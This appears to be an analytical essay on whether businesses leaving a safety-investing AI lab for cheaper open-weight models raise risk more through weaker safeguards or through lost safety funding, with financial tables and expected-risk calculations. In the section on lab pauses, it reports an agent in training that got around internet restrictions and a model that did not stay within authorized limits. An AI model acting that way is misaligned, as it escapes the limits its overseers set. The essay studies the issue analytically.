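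Like a subsidy, revenue from customers helps a lab buy compute. If the same reasoning applies, losing customers is more likely to increase risk when the lab is far more cautious than its rivals. Anthropic's grade in the *AI Safety Index* was only a little above OpenAI's but far above DeepSeek's, so the effect on risk could depend on which company is Anthropic's main rival. The grades are only a rough guide, because they don't measure how difficult a company believes safety is.

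Jensen and colleagues also find that when developers are alike, more expensive compute makes them safer only if performance improves faster with scale than safety does. This is another way a poorer lab could be safer.

### Competition and everyday safety

Race models suit catastrophic risk better than failures such as a chatbot giving a traveler bad legal advice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies failures of this second kind and explicitly leaves out catastrophe. In its setup, one developer sells an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies. Accidents cost the businesses money, and both they and the developer can pay for training that makes accidents rarer.

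Competition among the businesses can raise or lower their total investment in safety. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its competitors, so each one invests more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. But competition also reduces each business's sales and profits, so each has less to gain from safety and less money to pay for it.

The developer's safety training helps all its customers at once, but the developer can recover only part of the benefit through its fees, so it may invest too little. The developer's return on this training also grows with the number of businesses it serves. Losing customers therefore gives it less reason to invest in this kind of safety, even if it has as much cash as Anthropic.

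Tsoy's appendix considers businesses that can choose an open-weight model. If they only use that option to bargain, the developer charges less but invests the same amount in safety. If they use the open-weight model, the developer's safety investment no longer helps them and each must pay for its own, so total safety investment is generally lower. Lindy's switch is an example of the second case.

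The result that lower fees leave safety investment unchanged holds only if the developer stays in business and can always pay for profitable investments, which a lab short of cash might not be able to do. The result also covers only accidents that cost customers money. If an email assistant helps a user defraud a stranger, the loss falls on the stranger and may cost the assistant's maker nothing, so customers have much less reason to pay for preventing it.

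### What labs have done under pressure

Anthropic's revenue was growing fast when the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped an important unilateral commitment to pause if the company couldn't make its models safe enough. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

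Departing customers can't explain that decision, since open-weight models still had less than 4% of spending on Vercel's gateway in April. Competition with other frontier labs is a more likely cause. The importance of a lead fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues. If cheaper models took enough revenue to shrink Anthropic's lead, Anthropic would have less reason to pause under its new policy, even if its safety budget stayed the same.

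The policy had also changed before. Anthropic originally promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. According to Obsolete, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, it had set capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. Anthropic replied that later revisions had made the 2023 policy outdated.

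Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints, according to Yeni Şafak. It also says that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. Anthropic expects the market to reward trustworthy AI, but Wang and Soni note that it describes the returns on its safety spending as unclear.

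Still, labs sometimes hold back without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Amodei says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thinks Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead as a result. Anthropic also keeps biological safeguards so strict that competitors cite them when promoting their own models. A lab with less money or a smaller lead might find these choices harder.

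The test break-ins led to more pauses. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

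OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. It paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

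These pauses are evidence that competition doesn't always prevent a lab from pausing alone. But they came after serious incidents, and OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act, since businesses are unlikely to want an agent that ignores its limits. The pauses were also far shorter than the delays in Gan's common-rule case. By November, OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra ready for SecureBio to test.

A longer slowdown would probably require an agreement. *Safer AI through more powerful models?* in The Business Times points out that Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's September call for slower development. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. Gan's model gives a reason for this reluctance. When one of three labs in the model cuts its capability research to the level a common rule would set, the others slow only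 partly, and the industry gets 27% of the reduction in risk that a rule for everyone would bring.

Labs may also worry that competition law forbids such an agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that joint safety measures, including an agreed pause, could attract antitrust scrutiny because companies that pause together restrict output. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 covers safety controls and audits but sets no limit on the speed of development, so it leaves the legal question open and, in Gan's model, does nothing to slow the race.

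### Where the customers' money goes

Departing customers could speed up the AI race if their money funded new models at other developers. Those developers earn more from customers who buy from them directly, and may earn nothing from those who, like Lindy, use a third-party host.

Two of these developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, publish accounts because they are listed in Hong Kong, where Z.ai trades as Zhipu. The table shows their results for the first half of 2026. MiniMax's figures come from MiniMax (2026). Z.ai's come from 杨 (2026), *智谱 2026 年上半年归母亏损 20.71 亿元，同比亏损收窄 12.1%*, and are converted at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

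| First half of 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Gross profit (revenue minus the cost of providing the service) | $38 million | $21 million |
| Research and development | $318 million | $297 million |
| Gross profit as a share of research and development | 12% | 7% |

The two companies' entire gross profit would have covered only a small part of their research costs. Investors paid for most of the research. MiniMax raised HK$4.82 billion when it listed in January and another HK$16.04 billion in July, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*. The July money, about $2 billion, would pay for more than three years of research at the first-half rate of spending.

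A customer's move therefore takes far more research money from an American lab than it gives to a Chinese one. Anthropic keeps about 66 cents of an average dollar of revenue after the costs of serving and selling. If the customer buys the same work from Z.ai at half the price, Z.ai receives 50 cents and makes about 13 cents of gross profit. At a tenth of the price, its gross profit is less than 3 cents. If the customer uses a host that pays Z.ai no fee, Z.ai gets nothing.

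Sales are becoming more important, though. 北京商报's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's comparison of MiniMax and Z.ai, reports that MiniMax's annualized revenue passed $800 million in August. At MiniMax's first-half margin, that would produce about $143 million of gross profit a year, enough to cover roughly a quarter of its research spending at the first-half rate. Z.ai's margin, however, fell from 50% to 26.4% in a year as the company moved from installing models on customers' own machines to selling access online, according to 虎嗅网's *国产大模型双雄，狭路相逢智谱胜？* (2026).

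Growing sales can also attract investment, but investors seem to care even more about model quality. 虎嗅网 notes that investors valued Z.ai at 4.6 times as much as MiniMax, although its revenue was only 1.2 times as high, and attributes the difference to Z.ai's stronger models. Z.ai's market value briefly passed HK$1 trillion in June after it released GLM-5.2, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). If a strong release brings in more money than years of sales, these developers have good reason to keep racing whether or not American businesses switch to them.

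Investors could lose patience with Chinese AI start-ups. Z.ai's first-half revenue was about 30% below analysts' average forecast, and a price war has raised doubts about whether such companies can become profitable, according to 联合早报's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续* (2026). If the money ran out, Z.ai or MiniMax would have to raise prices or release fewer models. American labs might then win back customers who need the newest abilities, but routine work would be harder to regain because hosting companies could keep selling access to the models already published without paying for any research.

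## The two channels compared on one scale

When a business leaves a safety-investing lab, more misuse may get past safeguards, the lab may do less safety research, and its capability research may slow down. We can rank these effects by how much each changes the yearly probability of a catastrophe, using chances in a million to keep the numbers readable (one in a million is 0.0001 percentage points). Fraud and other everyday harm need a separate estimate in money.

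### Estimates of catastrophic risk

For misuse, the most useful forecast comes from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. AI's help would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk.

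That figure may be too high. After the laboratory trial in which AI failed to help novices, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Generalist forecasters with strong track records had also predicted the trial's result more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts.

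In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds. The experts could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. They put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21% over five years, or 12% if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. For AI systems that pursue unintended goals, the figures were about 17% and 9%.

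These estimates use a lenient threshold for a catastrophe, since $100 billion in losses is enough even without a million deaths. The experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions. Forecasting tournaments that asked about much deadlier events produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

Estimates of the chance of losing control of AI vary just as widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The question did not specify a time frame. Gan cites a forecast by the group Samotsvety of a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Amodei's often-quoted 10% to 25% is harder to use because, according to *The three main doctrines on the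 future of AI* (2025), it combines failures of the model with misuse by people.

| Estimate | As published | Per year, if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| AI's addition to epidemic risk | 1.2 points a year | 1.2% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks (Saeri and colleagues) | 21% in five years | 4.6% |
| Misaligned AI (Saeri and colleagues) | 17% in five years | 3.7% |
| Misaligned AI takeover (Samotsvety) | 25% by 2100 | 0.4% |
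| Extinction or disempowerment (AI researchers' median) | 5%, no date | 0.07% if spread to 2100 |

### What a dollar of safety research averts

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even a 1% risk of doom. But estimating the harm from lost safety funding requires knowing how much risk a given amount of research removes, which willingness to pay doesn't measure.

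*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) comes closer, though its model estimates the value of shares of compute, not of dollars or researchers. It uses the takeoff period from Gan's work on racing labs, with one lab that can take compute from its customers and use it for safety. In the model, raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 14.8%, with capability research unchanged, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%.

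The same formulas give the effect of a small cut. The half of safety learning that depends on dedicated compute grows with the square root of that compute, so losing 1% of it slows learning overall by about 0.25%. At full speed, each month of learning reduces all later danger by about 8%, or 0.086 on the logarithmic scale the model uses. The danger arrives, on average, 15.6 months into the period. The percentage rise in danger for each 1% of safety compute lost is therefore:

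> 0.25 × 0.086 × 15.6 ≈ 0.34

This is probably far too high for the work a lab would drop today, which is presumably its least useful. Gan chose the speed of safety learning so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, a target based on the AI Futures Project's judgment of a strict safety regime. The model also starts with AI that can do machine learning engineering by itself, so we can infer little from it about research done before then.

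Labs' reactions reduce the value further. If every lab doubled its safety share from 5% to 10% and kept its speed, the risk would be about 65% under the formulas. In Gan's racing model, the labs respond by speeding up, so the risk falls only to 67.5% and about a quarter of the benefit is lost.

For these reasons, the central estimate below uses a tenth of Gan's value, though the choice of a tenth is a guess. Losing 1% of safety compute then raises the danger by 0.034%.

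### The inputs

Nobody counts attempts at mass killing, so here the usage product replaces the number of attempts and the harm per success with an expert forecast of the risk if every would-be attacker got AI's help. The remaining factors describe how much of that risk a switch affects.

Only Anthropic has published the accounts needed to estimate lost safety funding. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each the same size as Anthropic, the three labs together would have $98 billion of revenue and spend $2.1 billion on safety compute a year, at Anthropic's rate for the first half of 2026. Both cases assume that the labs don't recover the lost revenue.

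| Input | 10% of revenue lost | 30% of revenue lost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of catastrophe if every would-be attacker got AI's help | 1.2% | 1.2% | Inferred from forecasts |
| Attackers who would start with a guarded lab's models | 50% | 50% | Assumed |
| The labs' requests that move to less-guarded models | 20% | 60% | Inferred from prices |
| Attackers who would find no help elsewhere | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Assumed |
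| Rise in the chance that the model helps | 60 points | 60 points | Measured in tests |
| Revenue lost per year | $9.8 billion | $29.3 billion | Measured for Anthropic, assumed for the others |
| Pass-through to safety compute | 1 cent per dollar | 2 cents per dollar | Inferred from accounts |
| Yearly risk of losing control of AI | 0.5% | 0.5% | Inferred from surveys |
| Rise in that risk per 1% of safety compute lost | 0.034% | 0.034% | Assumed |

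The share of requests lost exceeds the share of revenue lost because customers move cheap work first. Claude Haiku's price was about half the closed labs' average on Vercel's gateway in July, so if the departing work were priced like Haiku, a 10% loss of revenue would mean a loss of roughly 20% of tokens. If price cuts caused part of the revenue loss, fewer requests would move. Pass-through doubles in the larger case because managers would find it harder to cover a 30% loss from reserves.

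### Two losses of revenue

For a 10% loss, the usage term is:

> 1.2% × 50% × 20% × 0.1% × 60% = 0.7 in a million per year

In the funding channel, the labs would lose $98 million of safety compute, or 4.6% of the total. The yearly risk of losing control is 0.5%, and each 1% of safety compute lost raises it by 0.034% of that level. The 4.6% loss would therefore raise the risk by 0.16% of its level, which would add 7.8 in a million per year.

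The benefit of slower capability research is harder to subtract, because it depends on why a dollar of safety compute buys so little safety. The next table assumes that the three labs cut capability compute by the same 4.6% and that no other developer takes their place. It shows changes in yearly risk, in chances per million, after a 10% loss of revenue.

| Assumption about safety research | Less safety compute | Slower capability research | Net |
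|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as Gan assumes | +77 | −76 | About 0 |
| A tenth as productive | +8 | +12 | +20 |
| As productive, but 95% of learning needs no dedicated compute | +8 | −76 | −68 |

Slowing down adds risk if safety research achieves little in general, because the extra time doesn't help much and the lab mostly spends longer exposed to models it can't control. Gan finds that this happens when safety research is less than about 16% as productive as in the baseline, for a lab that gives safety 14.8% of its compute.

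Safety dollars may also buy little because most learning comes from other sources, such as studying models already in use. In that case, extra months are valuable even though extra compute isn't, and the benefit of the slowdown is many times larger than the loss from forgone research. Someone who doubts the value of the labs' safety spending therefore has to decide which of these reasons for doubt they accept.

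| Change in yearly risk, in a million | 10% of revenue lost | 30% of revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
| Usage term | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Funding term | 8 | 47 |
| Funding term after the slowdown | −68 to +20 | −410 to +120 |

The 30% column scales the funding effects proportionally, which slightly understates the effect of large cuts. If rivals outside the three labs kept up the pace of development, the slowdown would have little effect in either direction, and the values in the last row would move towards those in the row above.

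### The break-even value

With the central inputs, $100 million a year of safety compute lowers yearly risk by about 8 in a million. The funding term would still equal the usage term if the same money lowered risk by only 0.7 in a million in the 10% case, or 0.4 in a million in the 30% case. Neither break-even value includes the slowdown.

In the 10% case, break-even means spending about $140 trillion for each catastrophe averted. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts the economic cost of an engineered pandemic as deadly as the Black Death at $120 trillion. Safety research at break-even would therefore cost more per catastrophe averted than that pandemic would. Anyone who thinks the labs' safety spending is worth the money for preventing catastrophes is already assuming that it averts them at or above the break-even rate.

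This argument doesn't show that the spending is worth the money. It also depends on the usage term being small, which in turn depends on the guess that only one attacker in 1,000 would find no help elsewhere.

### Which input reverses the ranking

Both terms rest on guesses. If one term changes and the other stays fixed, the ranking in the 10% case reverses only if the usage term rises to 7.8 in a million or the funding term falls to 0.7.

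| Input | Plausible range | Resulting term, in a million | Ranking reverses at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if every attacker got help | 0.1–4.6% | Usage 0.06–2.8 | 13% |
| Attackers who start with a guarded lab | 10–100% | Usage 0.1–1.4 | Never |
| Requests that move | 10–80% | Usage 0.4–2.9 | Never |
| Attackers with no help elsewhere | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20 | Usage 0.07–36 | About 1 in 90 |
| Rise in the chance of help | 35–90 points | Usage 0.4–1.1 | Never |
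| Pass-through | 0–2 cents | Funding 0–16 | 0.09 cents |
| Risk of losing control | 0.07–3.7% | Funding 1.1–58 | 0.05% |
| Rise in risk per 1% of safety compute lost | 0–0.34% | Funding 0–78 | 0.003% |

Three inputs can reverse the ranking of the two channels when varied within their ranges. The safeguard gap can't, even at its widest, although researchers have measured it more carefully than anything else in the table. Better jailbreak tests would therefore do little to settle which channel is larger. Evidence on what attackers do after a refusal, and on whether labs protect safety budgets when revenue falls, would help much more.

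One attacker in 90 is a lot to expect among people who have planned a mass-casualty attack for months. The figure is more plausible during the protected period, but a business that switches in that period moves to a model that can't help with the attack either.

Pass-through could easily be low enough to bring the funding term below the usage term. At the quarter of a cent per dollar implied by Anthropic's third-quarter spending, the funding term would be about 2 in a million, still above the usage term. If managers fully protected safety work from cuts, the funding term would be zero.

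### Everyday harm in money

A probability of catastrophe can't describe fraud and hijacking, because they happen too often. AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that systematic data on how common and severe they are is limited. An estimate therefore has to start from an invented figure for losses.

Suppose opportunistic misusers of the three labs' models cause $1 billion of losses a year, and hijacked agents running on those models cause another $100 million. We can calculate the increase in losses from the success rates invented earlier. Of every 100 opportunistic attempts, 11 get help from somewhere when the product runs on a guarded model, compared with 20 when it runs on a less-guarded one. Hijackings succeed six times as often on the less-guarded model.

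| Extra losses per year | 20% of requests move | 60% of requests move |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic misuse | $160 million | $490 million |
| Hijacked agents | $100 million | $300 million |
| Total | $260 million | $790 million |

The first row is an upper limit for these inputs, since spam filters and banks stop some of the extra fraud.

Everyday harm is probably the larger part of usage-layer harm. Even at $120 trillion per catastrophe, a risk of 0.7 in a million amounts to only about $86 million in expected harm a year. The *Playbook* counts $50,000 per death as part of its pandemic figure. At that rate, an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cost $5 billion, and the same risk would amount to less than $4,000 a year.

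The ranking of the two channels also depends on the value assigned to a catastrophe. At $120 trillion, the funding term for a 10% loss is about $930 million, more than the usage-layer total. Usage-layer harm would be larger if present losses from opportunists and hijackers were above roughly $3.6 billion instead of $1.1 billion. If the value per catastrophe were much lower, everyday harm would dominate both channels.

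### Timing and reversibility

Misuse can increase the day a business switches to a model with weaker safeguards, and it can fall the day the business switches back or adds its own filters. If Lindy went back to Claude, its users would regain Claude's safeguards immediately. That would end the extra exposure, though money already stolen may never be recovered.

The harm from lost research, by contrast, would come later and last. The labs would draw on cash first, so they might not cut safety research for a year or two, and the missing results would matter only when they were needed for a later model. In Gan's model, cutting safety compute by 4.6% for a year and then restoring it would leave all later danger about 1.2% higher, or about 0.12% higher if safety research is a tenth as productive.

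A lab could spend more on safety later to make up the loss, but safety work done later reduces risk less. The best schedule Gan tested puts more than a third of compute into safety at the start and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. At the same cost to customers, this schedule lowers the risk from 75% to 51%, while a constant share lowers it to 58%. If powerful AI is near, research lost now may be hard to make up for.

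Other funders could replace part of the lost funding before that happens. Coefficient Giving's $40 million offer for technical safety research would cover about two fifths of the $98 million lost in the smaller case, though only for one year. If outside money paid for equally useful research to replace three quarters of the lost work, the funding term would fall to about 2 in a million.

### What multiplying uncertain factors can show

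The term is 0.0004 in a million with all five usage inputs at their lowest values and about 1,700 in a million with all five at their highest, nearly five million times as much. Both extremes require every guess to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range narrows to about 3,000-fold, which is still far too wide to treat the result as a forecast.

The central result isn't an average of the possibilities either. Suppose there is a 90% chance that one attacker in 1,000 would find no help elsewhere and a 10% chance that one in 20 would. The average is about one in 170, which raises the usage term from 0.7 to 4 in a million. Most of the expected harm then comes from the unlikely case. The funding term grows similarly if there is some chance that Gan's full value is right.

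Some errors also affect both estimates. If AI becomes dangerous sooner than expected, the risks of misuse and of losing control probably rise together, which changes the size of both estimates more than which one is larger. Neither estimate includes some other connections between the channels. For example, safety research produces the next generation of safeguards, so a funding cut could eventually raise misuse among customers who never left.

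The calculation is still useful for testing arguments. Someone who claims that departing customers greatly increase catastrophic misuse has to assume that a much larger share of attackers would otherwise find no help, because no other usage input can make up the difference on its own.

### The case for each answer

The case that weaker safeguards do more harm than lost safety funding is easiest to make for everyday crime, because opportunists and victims use whatever model a product runs on. For catastrophic misuse, the case holds only if more than about one in 90 determined attackers would give up after a refusal, or if the safety budget hardly responds to lost revenue. The users Anthropic reported over possible biological weapons work suggest that some dangerous people stay with monitored services. But if most of them would download a model once Claude blocked them, the case fails for catastrophic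 misuse.

The view that lost safety funding does more harm than weaker safeguards can hold even if safety research has very little value. In the 10% case, a hundredth of Gan's figure would be just enough. But a lab's lost revenue could reduce risk overall if it delays dangerous capabilities while safety learning continues. This view therefore requires either that rivals keep up the pace, so the lab's cuts don't slow the field, or that managers cut safety research more deeply than capability research.

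Both terms may also be too small to matter. With the central inputs, misuse and loss of control together pose a yearly risk of up to 17,000 in a million. A 10% loss of revenue adds about 8.5 in a million before accounting for the slowdown, and a 30% loss adds about 49, or 0.3% of the total. A single decision to publish a dangerous model's weights, or to race ahead without adequate safeguards, could plausibly change the risk by far more.

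That answer depends on revenue losses staying moderate and on safety research being much less productive than Gan assumes. At Gan's full value, a 30% loss would add an annual risk of about 460 in a million before the slowdown. The answer would also fail if lost revenue pushed the most careful lab off the frontier, because the calculation includes cuts to research budgets but not the loss of a lab's influence on its rivals.
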